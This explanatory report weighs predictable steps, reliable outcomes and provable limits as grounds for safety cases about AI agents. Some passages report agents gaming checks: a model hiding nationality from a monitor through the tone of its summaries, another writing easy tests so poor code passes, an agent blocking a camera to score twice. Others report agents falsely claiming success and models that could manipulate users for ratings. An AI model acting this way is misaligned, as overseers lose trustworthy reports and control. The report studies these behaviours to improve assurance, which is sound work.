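# Reliable outcomes without predictable actions as a basis for AI assurance

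## Predictable steps, reliable outcomes and safety cases

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as tool calls, and observing the results. Many agents run on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece and can operate other software by writing requests to it. Companies use agents for programming, research and customer service, and someone must first judge whether the agent is safe enough for the job. That judgement is harder than for ordinary software because an agent may reach the right result almost every time even though nobody, including its developers, can predict which actions it will take. Researchers disagree about whether trust in such a system should rest on predictable actions, a record of good results, or hard limits on what the agent can bring about.

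For example, a customer-service agent might issue refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $40 back. The agent asks for an email address, checks it against the account, looks up the order, refunds the card and sends a confirmation. A *step* is one action of the agent, such as a tool call, message or movement. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the agent's steps and observations in one run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, records a run more simply, as a list of tool calls followed by the closing message. Each call consists of the tool's name and the values passed to it. Separating the two matters for refunds because the agent may call the refund tool in every run but enter a different amount each time.

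The *outcome* is the state of the world when the run ends, including any side effects the specification names. The agent's own report does not establish it. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say in its closing message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also sketches a test for a refund agent that covers both the outcome (a resolved ticket and a processed refund) and the trajectory (an identity check, a refund call for at most $100, and a confirmation).

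An agent's report often differs from the actual outcome. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and order changes, and grades runs mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Of almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended with a clean sign-off and included at least one call to a tool that changes records. An evaluator who checked only for those two signs would have passed all of that 81%.

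The *operating domain* is the range of conditions that a safety claim covers. For the refund agent, it might include chats in English, orders under $100 and one version of the model. Li and colleagues had a language model play the customer and instructed it to stay patient, keep to its goal and invent nothing. Their success rates therefore hold for customers who behave that way, but a real shop also has customers who don't.

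### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and require operators to show how they met them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed, each after disasters of its own.

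Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the refund agent, the objective could be the claim that fewer than one run in 10,000 sends money to the wrong person or sends more than the policy allows. The scope is the operating domain. The evidence might be test logs, a review of the payment software and a report from outsiders who tried to trick the agent. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. It has to explain, for instance, why the test conversations resemble the ones the shop will get.

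Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The safety claim should be more demanding when the stakes are higher. In their sketch for a general-purpose model, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be no higher than one in ten million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document maintained from the start of development to decommissioning.

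Habli and colleagues report a serious criticism of safety cases, that there is little robust evidence they work as a way of regulating. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 warned that producing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. The value of a safety case depends on what its argument is based on, and people disagree about what that basis should be for AI agents.

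### How predictability and reliability come apart

*Step-level predictability* is the degree to which someone can say in advance which steps an agent will take. *Outcome-level reliability* is the probability that a run ends in an acceptable outcome under stated conditions. An agent can have either one without the other.

Suppose a billing script misplaces a decimal point and refunds $4 for every $40 kettle. Anyone who has read the code can predict each step, but every customer gets the wrong amount. By contrast, spectators can be confident that a strong chess engine will beat them, even though they cannot predict its next move. The builders of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its next move either.

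Language-model agents fall between the script and the chess engine. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models 8,000 times in total on 200 factual questions and found between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences for every ten runs on identical input. Yagubyan found more consistency in 1,140 runs on six models that are now old. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the values they entered agreed less, at 0.69.

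In both experiments, agents that behaved more consistently between runs succeeded more often. Mehta's agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they took at most two paths, and 41–65% of the time where they took four or more. Yagubyan found that 90% of runs were correct where the tool sequence was most stable and 61% where it was least stable, but found no significant link between success and the values. Stable steps are therefore some evidence of good outcomes, but weak evidence on their own, because an agent can also fail consistently, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out. Yagubyan's result about values also can't be safely applied to refunds, because changing the amount of a refund does harm, while rewording a search query does not.

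### Where unpredictable steps come from

Chance is the most familiar source of unpredictability. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can often turn off this random choice, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did so wherever the models allowed it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Runs of the same task still differed because of numerical noise. Computers round long decimals, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of other requests on the server. When two words have nearly equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen, and everything after that word may then differ.

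Steps also become hard to predict when many parts interact. The refund agent deals with a customer, a database, a payment service and perhaps other agents, and what each does next depends on what the others have just done. Even when every part follows simple rules, as the robots in a swarm do, people may be unable to predict what the parts will do together without running the system. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives a small example in which a coding agent hands parts of a clean-up job to sub-agents, which may go through the files in different orders.

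The remaining source of surprise is a system that searches better than its observer. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess engine could play as well as the engine does, so a weaker player has to expect surprises. Anthropic reports a case similar to the refund desk example. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind. It technically failed the test, and the airline may not have welcomed the loophole.

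Removing all randomness from an agent makes it repeatable, meaning that the same input leads to the same steps, but not necessarily predictable. A chess engine with no randomness will repeat a game if its opponent repeats their moves, but the opponent still won't have predicted the engine's moves the first time.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The usual measures capture repeatability because evaluators can compute it from a set of runs without asking anyone for a forecast. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the simplest measure, *outcome consistency*, by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on that task that succeed, and averaging the scores over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p),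 which equals (2p − 1)².

In their example, an airline agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, hardly better than a coin toss. The score rises to 0.64 at p = 0.9, but it is also 0.64 at p = 0.1 and a perfect 1 at p = 0. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page that explains the measures, acknowledges that the score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. High outcome consistency can therefore mean consistent failure, so readers need the success rate to interpret the score.

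*Trajectory consistency* compares the steps an agent takes in different runs. One score compares how often each type of action occurs. Another compares their order. It takes the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, pays and confirms in one run, but looks up the order before verifying the identity in another. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first score is 1. Matching their order takes two replacements in a sequence of four, so the order score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The customer gets the same money in both runs, but the second breaks a rule, listed among Barke and Murali's examples, that the agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving the order.

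Two further measures concern repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a pass@8 of 0.99999999 and a pass^8 of about 0.43. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate many candidates and keep one that passes the tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents in retail and airline customer service, where the agent has to get every conversation right.

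With real data, evaluators count combinations of runs. The five runs in the airline example form ten pairs, three of which contain only approvals, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3.

Because all these measures start from single tasks, they can separate agents that look alike on average. The second and third agents in this table both succeed in 60% of runs:

| Agent | Outcome consistency | pass@8 | pass^8 |
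|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with p = 0.9 on every task | 0.64 | almost 1 | 0.43 |
| Succeeds with p = 0.6 on every task | 0.04 | 0.999 | 0.017 |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The results of Li and colleagues, who gave each model 20 attempts at each of their 507 tasks, show a similar contrast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, in 57.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and never passed 147, while Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and never passed 31. Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of GPT-6 Astra's 147 failed tasks at least once, so broken tasks, which Anthropic warns are the most common reason a strong model never passes a task, cannot be the main explanation for GPT-6 Astra's consistent failures.

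Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. They consider an agent with fixed weak spots far more manageable than one that can fail on any request. An operator can route the affected requests to a person, but only if the operator knows where the weak spots are. A shop that never tested refunds to gift cards may learn of the problem from its customers, after the agent has given the same wrong answer to everyone who asked about one.

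### Three positions

Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must ultimately show that the outcome is a system that is safe enough. Showing that the design follows a standard or that the tests were the best available is not enough. This leaves open what should support the claim that the system is safe enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have traditionally wanted deterministic behaviour from critical software, and Rabanser and colleagues take from those fields the lesson that variance is a liability. Barke and Murali answer that "determinism is not the goal". They argue that programmers have long built predictable software on unpredictable machinery, such as the scheduler that decides which process runs next, by constraining what the machinery may do. Their sample rules for agents include a spending limit on tool calls and an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe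 state.

Supporters of predictable steps argue that a safety case should be based on knowing what the agent will do, because assessors can check in advance only what they can foresee. Supporters of reliable outcomes reply that the agent's route does not matter if it ends in an acceptable state often enough, so they would base the case on a measured probability of success across the operating domain. A third group would base it on limits to the states the agent can reach, so that no sequence of steps, foreseen or not, leads to a refund above $100 or a payment to a customer whose identity nobody has checked.

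## The case for predictable steps

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power want deterministic software because software failures there can kill people. A reactor protection system shuts down a reactor when a reading such as temperature or pressure crosses a limit. If it usually reacts in half a second but occasionally takes a minute, it could fail to prevent an accident despite its good average. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Supporters of predictable steps think AI agents whose mistakes could do comparable harm should meet a standard at least as strict.

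### What determinism gives an engineer

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome from earlier operations and data, repeatably and within a set time. "Outcome" here means the result of a single computation, such as a command to move the rudder, so it corresponds to one of an agent's steps rather than to the result of the whole flight.

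The definition includes timing because a correct command can arrive too late. When a processor has several cores, the programs on them compete for the same memory, and a program that has to wait may take much longer than it would alone. For critical software, the FAA expects manufacturers to identify how programs could interfere with one another and to verify a remedy. Its guidance doesn't cover processors that move programs from core to core during operation, unless the manufacturer can show that strict limits keep the behaviour deterministic. Rapita Systems, a company that helps manufacturers test such processors, says they can't meet the definition of determinism in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The FAA took its definition from another standard, so even aviation has had to adapt its idea of determinism to new hardware.

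DO-178C also shows what engineers can do with software that behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the standard's implicit safety argument. The standard sorts software by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which has no objectives. Even at Level D, manufacturers must show that the software's requirements follow from those of the larger system and that the finished program meets them.

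Traceability connects the requirements to the program. As Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains, engineers check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code traces back to at least one requirement. A hidden function would show up as code without a requirement. Manufacturers must also log problems and archive each version. They must control their build tools too, because a different version of a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can produce slightly different software. Engineers can then recreate any past version exactly when they investigate a fault.

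Suppose the refund desk ran on software of this kind. A test that refunds a $40 kettle today would give the same result tomorrow, so a different result would mean somebody had changed something. An engineer could point to the lines of code that make customers authenticate before anyone retrieves their order, and to the test that checks this rule. If a customer complained about a wrong amount, an engineer could reproduce the mistake by entering the same request in the archived version. An auditor could see from a single run how the desk treats that request.

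Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test of a language-model agent may pass in one run and fail in the next, although nobody has changed the agent. The developer then can't tell whether the failure reflects a defect, an unlucky random choice or a change in the agent's surroundings. An early misunderstanding may also go unnoticed until many steps later, which makes the cause harder to find. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying action sequences complicate compliance audits and change how an agent can fail.

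### Why a language model's steps vary

Most of the variation comes from the random choice of words, which developers control with a setting known as the *temperature*. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token takes more of the probability. Suppose the refund agent is choosing between three tokens that lead to different actions:

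| Token | Score | Probability at T = 2 | at T = 1 | at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| replace | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| escalate | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Even small chances of a different token matter in a long text. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at each of 100 positions, the model would choose it all 100 times in only 37% of runs. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. The same input should then always produce the same text, but on most services the rounding errors described earlier still cause differences.

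Horace He investigated these errors in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

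An AI model's answers to the same question can vary because of the way servers share their chips. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the chip may split its long sums differently when the server is busy and the batches are large. A user can't prevent this, because they have no control over other people's requests. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the many small processors in a graphics chip, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical.

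The researchers rewrote the three operations that involve such sums so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. To measure the effect, they had a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, answer the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. With the standard software, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in 992 of them, the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and in the other eight it wrote "New York City". With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 texts were identical.

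Repeatability made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the team improved one of the operations. The team had made little effort to optimise, so the remaining slowdown of about 60% could probably be reduced further. Other developers soon took up the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its use in SGLang, a program for running language models.

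Reproducing a model's answers exactly still requires the same equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers significantly. In models that reason at length, a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. A developer replaying a faulty refund would therefore need the old model, software and type of chip, much as aircraft makers keep their old compilers. The developer would also need the customer's messages and the database from that day, because an agent's steps depend on what it observes.

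Even then, the developer would have repeatable tests and replays but no traceability. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can identify which ones implement the rule about authentication. Even if the shop knew exactly how its agent handles one request, a slight rewording could produce behaviour it didn't expect.

### Steps that people can understand

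Some AI safety researchers argue for a looser kind of predictability. People need not know the exact steps in advance, but they should be able to understand each step and judge whether it is a good idea. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of the research organisation Ought made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They favour systems that divide a task into parts people understand and learn from feedback on each part, over systems that learn only from the final result. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers came to trust because they understood its plan and components, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

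One reason for this preference is that an evaluator can't wait 30 years to grade a 30-year forecast, so they have to look at the reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that a capable system may find it easier to corrupt a measure of outcomes than to do the job, since the measure records whether things seem good. If the shop trained its refund agent on customer ratings, for example, the agent might learn to talk customers into giving five stars.

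Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, explain why feedback on steps should help. An assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction can get more reward by nudging users towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant may still change what users want, but training does not encourage this because it brings no extra reward.

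Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training on the final result can almost always do better on any single measure than supervising the steps. Computer vision and language processing both started with more structured systems, which researchers replaced with systems trained end to end. A company that supervises steps may therefore have to accept a weaker product, at least by the measure its customers look at.

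### Experiments on feedback for steps

Uesato and colleagues tested the two kinds of feedback on school-level word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned to imitate complete human solutions, and another learned only from whether its final answers were right. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, in 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But among solutions with a correct final answer, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% from the first version and 19.8% from the second. In one such solution, the model correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

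Another result from the same experiments weakens the case for labelling steps. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's work, using only final answers. Its scores still agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels. Training the first model on these scores instead of on final answers cut its rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that outcome feedback works unusually well in mathematics because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In customer service, by contrast, manipulating people may well lead to higher ratings.

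In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for feedback on steps. They used harder problems and far more data, with human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities. The highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

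The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and the same solutions for both, and feedback on steps again produced the better reward model. But Lightman and colleagues never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that labelled steps produce a better reward model, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if it were trained to score well on that reward model.

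*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit quirks in the grader without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned graders with programmed checks, which suit steps that have a precise specification. A program can easily check whether a refund request contains a valid order number, but not whether the refund was a sensible decision. Many of an agent's actions are not clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate their value from the eventual outcome. Feedback on those steps is therefore partly feedback on outcomes.

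Labelling is also expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid this expense by rewarding a grader only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right. To predict well, the grader has to check the steps in its own reasoning, so it gets better at this without any labels. If the method works broadly, people could inspect an agent's steps without first paying for hundreds of thousands of labels.

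### MONA and cheating over several steps

An agent can also cheat through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows, so an early step that makes later cheating possible gets credit for the reward from cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

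Ordinary training looks for the action a in state s that maximises r(s, a) plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA instead maximises r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a), where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on the action's actual consequences. An agent that knows how to cheat in several steps therefore gains nothing from preparing to do so.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor but encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed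 doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. After MONA training, the model's decisions no longer depended on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. After ordinary training, it wrote easy tests and poor code that passed them. After MONA training, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' tests.

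MONA worked because it stopped later rewards from influencing earlier steps. The results don't show that checking every step prevents cheating, because the ordinary version received the same feedback on each step. MONA doesn't protect against a cheat that fits into a single step, and it also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers had a frozen model complete each loan decision and used the result as the approval, nationality began to play a role again.

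*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up on a third experiment from the original work. An agent in a small grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can also block a camera and score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA training, but the MONA agent had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced that overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have avoided cheating mainly because it had hardly learned to do anything.

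### Finding repeatable mistakes

Software can be wrong in the same way every time, and entirely predictable systems have caused serious accidents. This objection to predictability also applies to the aviation standard, DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon point out that software may satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to do its job, because the requirements may be wrong. They also found that the standard often gives no reason why meeting its objectives should be enough.

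Supporters of predictable steps reply that engineers can find and remove a mistake that repeats. Once the shop notices that its billing script refunds $4 instead of $40, an engineer can reproduce the error, change the code and rerun the same request to check the fix. An agent that overpays in one run out of 100 is much harder to repair. If it passes one test after the repair, the engineer has learned almost nothing, since the old version would have passed 99 times out of 100.

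This is a good reply, but it assumes that someone notices the mistake, and some of the benefits don't require determinism. An investigator with a complete record of the model's outputs and the tools' responses can see what went wrong in a failed run, even if nobody can reproduce it. Huo and colleagues base their approach to testing and debugging on such records, which developers can collect for any agent. They also point to methods that check for properties every run should have instead of exact outputs. Determinism still has an advantage in checking repairs, because a developer can put the new version in the same situation and know that any difference comes from the repair.

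The case for predictable steps is strongest for work that has a fixed procedure. When an agent processes a refund, an unexpected step often signals trouble, and an auditor may need to know that the agent followed the rules. Rabanser and colleagues include similarity of steps in their overall reliability score, but they say evaluators can leave it out for open-ended creative work.

In such work, the best step may be one that nobody expected. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later understood that it was brilliant. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because a human overseer could not have seen its value in advance.

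## The case for judging a planning agent by its outcomes

Nobody watching foresaw AlphaGo's move 37, but anyone who knew how strong the program was could have predicted that it would go on to win the game. People who favor judging agents by their outcomes think capable planners are generally like this. In their view, a planner that is better than its observers at a task is bound to surprise them, so an assessor who insists on predictable steps is in effect asking for a weaker planner.

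Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, sets out the argument. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. An editor rejected it, saying nobody could write such a story. An author can't work out what a much smarter character would do.

IBM's programmers could not have predicted all of Deep Blue's moves, or they could have played chess as well as it did. But they knew it chose moves by searching for positions that favoured it, so they could expect it to win. Arbital concludes that as a program becomes more capable, people should become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the result.

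Arbital adds that the argument may not hold in a simple, closed domain, where people may already know the best way to play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can improve on the known strategy. Much of a refund desk's work is similarly simple, so if an agent handles a refund for a $40 kettle in a surprising way, skill is an unlikely explanation.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Bad players are surprising too, so surprise alone can't justify confidence. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you estimate the probability of each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so in any given position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents. Yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

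Suppose that on every turn your forecast gives a 5% total probability to game-losing moves, because you can't rule them out. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using your forecast probabilities, then has an 87% chance of making at least one of these blunders in a 40-move game (1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87). Deep Blue will hardly ever make one, because the 5% reflects your uncertainty about its moves rather than how often it blunders.

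An unlikely move should also affect your expectations differently depending on which program plays it. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays one you thought was poor, the move is probably stronger than you thought, and you should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one at random, and your chances have improved.

Identical forecasts of the moves in a chess game can go with opposite forecasts of the result. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would reach only one forecast of the result, because it could multiply the move probabilities along every possible game and add up the probabilities of the games that end in a win. People can't do this for chess, so their beliefs about the result can go beyond their beliefs about the moves. A forecast of an agent's steps therefore can't justify an assessor's confidence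 in its outcomes. That confidence has to come from knowledge of the process that chooses the steps.

Much of the variation in language-model agents comes from random word choice, so it is more like RandomBlue's than Deep Blue's. Mehta's agents were also right less often where their paths varied more. Harder questions may explain both the variation and the errors, but the result doesn't support the idea that varied steps are a sign of skill.

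### What an assessor has to know instead

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the necessary knowledge in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. In his example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, and doesn't even need to know where in the city the drive begins, but is still confident of arriving. This confidence depends on believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

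A shop would similarly need to believe that its refund agent is aiming at a correct refund, can plan the necessary tool calls, and has accurate information about customers and payments. The visitor can rely on having known the friend for years, but the shop needs evidence for each belief, and the agent's fluent messages to customers are not enough.

A commenter on the essay thought there was nothing remarkable about the airport drive. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature stays stable because the heating responds to whatever disturbs it. For an assessor, this may be a more useful comparison than chess, since engineers can check whether an agent has such feedback. For instance, a refund agent could check whether its payment went through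 and try again if it didn't. Many agents seem to do this badly. In most of the failed runs that Li and colleagues recorded, the agent finished as if it had succeeded.

### Proving a result for every choice of action

For some systems, an assessor can calculate a guarantee about the outcome without knowing how the agent chooses its actions. The usual tool is a *Markov decision process*. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, defines this as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The model doesn't specify which action the agent will choose, so the assessor calculates the lowest probability of reaching the goal under any way of choosing. If that is at least 0.99, the agent will reach the goal with at least that probability whatever it does.

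Let x_s be this lowest probability when the agent starts from state s. It is 1 if s is already the goal, and 0 if some way of choosing actions is certain to miss the goal. For every other state,

x_s = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x_s′,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For each action, the formula averages the values of the states that may come next, weighted by their probabilities. It then keeps the average for the worst action.

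An agent may base its choices on everything that has happened so far, or on a coin toss, so it has infinitely many possible strategies. The formula covers all of them because memory and randomness can't make the worst result any worse. Forejt and colleagues note that there is always a worst strategy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state.

This makes the method attractive for language models, whose choices are hard to predict. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes models whose states record facts such as whether a customer has authenticated or whether the agent has exceeded its budget. Some of these models treat the language model as an unpredictable oracle, so engineers don't have to explain how it arrives at its answers.

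Suppose the refund agent can pay by reversing the card charge, which works in 70% of attempts, or by bank transfer, which works in 80%. It may make up to five attempts and use the two methods in any order. A failed attempt changes nothing. Let V_n be the lowest probability of success with n attempts left. Then V_0 = 0, and

V_n = min over p of [p + (1 − p) · V_(n−1)],

where p is 0.7 or 0.8. The card is always the worse choice. This gives 0.7 for one attempt, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 for two, and 1 − 0.3^5 = 0.9976 for five. The agent therefore succeeds at least about 99.8% of the time, even if nobody can predict any of its choices.

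Now suppose that 1% of failed attempts send the money to a stranger who keeps it. The agent can carry on after only 99% of its failures, so the formula becomes

V_n = min over p of [p + 0.99 · (1 − p) · V_(n−1)].

| Attempts allowed | Lowest success rate if failures are harmless | Lowest success rate if 1% of failures are irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
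| 4 | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.6% |

With five attempts, the guarantee falls from about 99.8% to about 99.3%. This means the worst-case failure rate almost triples, from 0.24% to 0.66%, and about two thirds of the failures are now payments to strangers. Even with unlimited attempts, the agent might fail 0.4% of the time, and every one of those failures would be a payment to a stranger.

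### When some choices are bad

The agent's choice hardly mattered in the refund example because both ways of paying were reasonably good. It matters much more in an example from Forejt and colleagues, where a system can use either a safe procedure, which succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise returns it to the start, or a risky one, which succeeds half the time and otherwise fails completely. If the system always uses the safe procedure, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it takes the risk, its chance may be only 50%, so that is the highest guarantee that holds whatever it chooses. An assessor who wants a better guarantee has to forbid the risky procedure or learn something about how the system tends to choose.

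Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, had language models write rules that forbid bad choices. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move went as intended 70% of the time and slipped sideways 30% of the time. A rule might forbid any move that could slip into the obstacle's path. Checking software then calculated the worst result that the remaining moves allowed. The robot had to reach each place with a probability of at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way there with a probability of at least 0.7. If the worst case met these thresholds, so would any controller that followed the rules, whichever permitted moves it chose.

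The models wrote their rules for maps of at most 11 by 11 squares. Claude Haiku 5.5, the best-known of the smaller models tested, produced rules that passed the check on about 90% of new maps of up to 20 by 20 squares, compared with 77% for the best conventional method. Checking a stored set of rules took a few seconds, so a robot could do it before setting out in a new building. But no rules passed on long games of Pac-Man, where the threshold was close to the best result any strategy could achieve.

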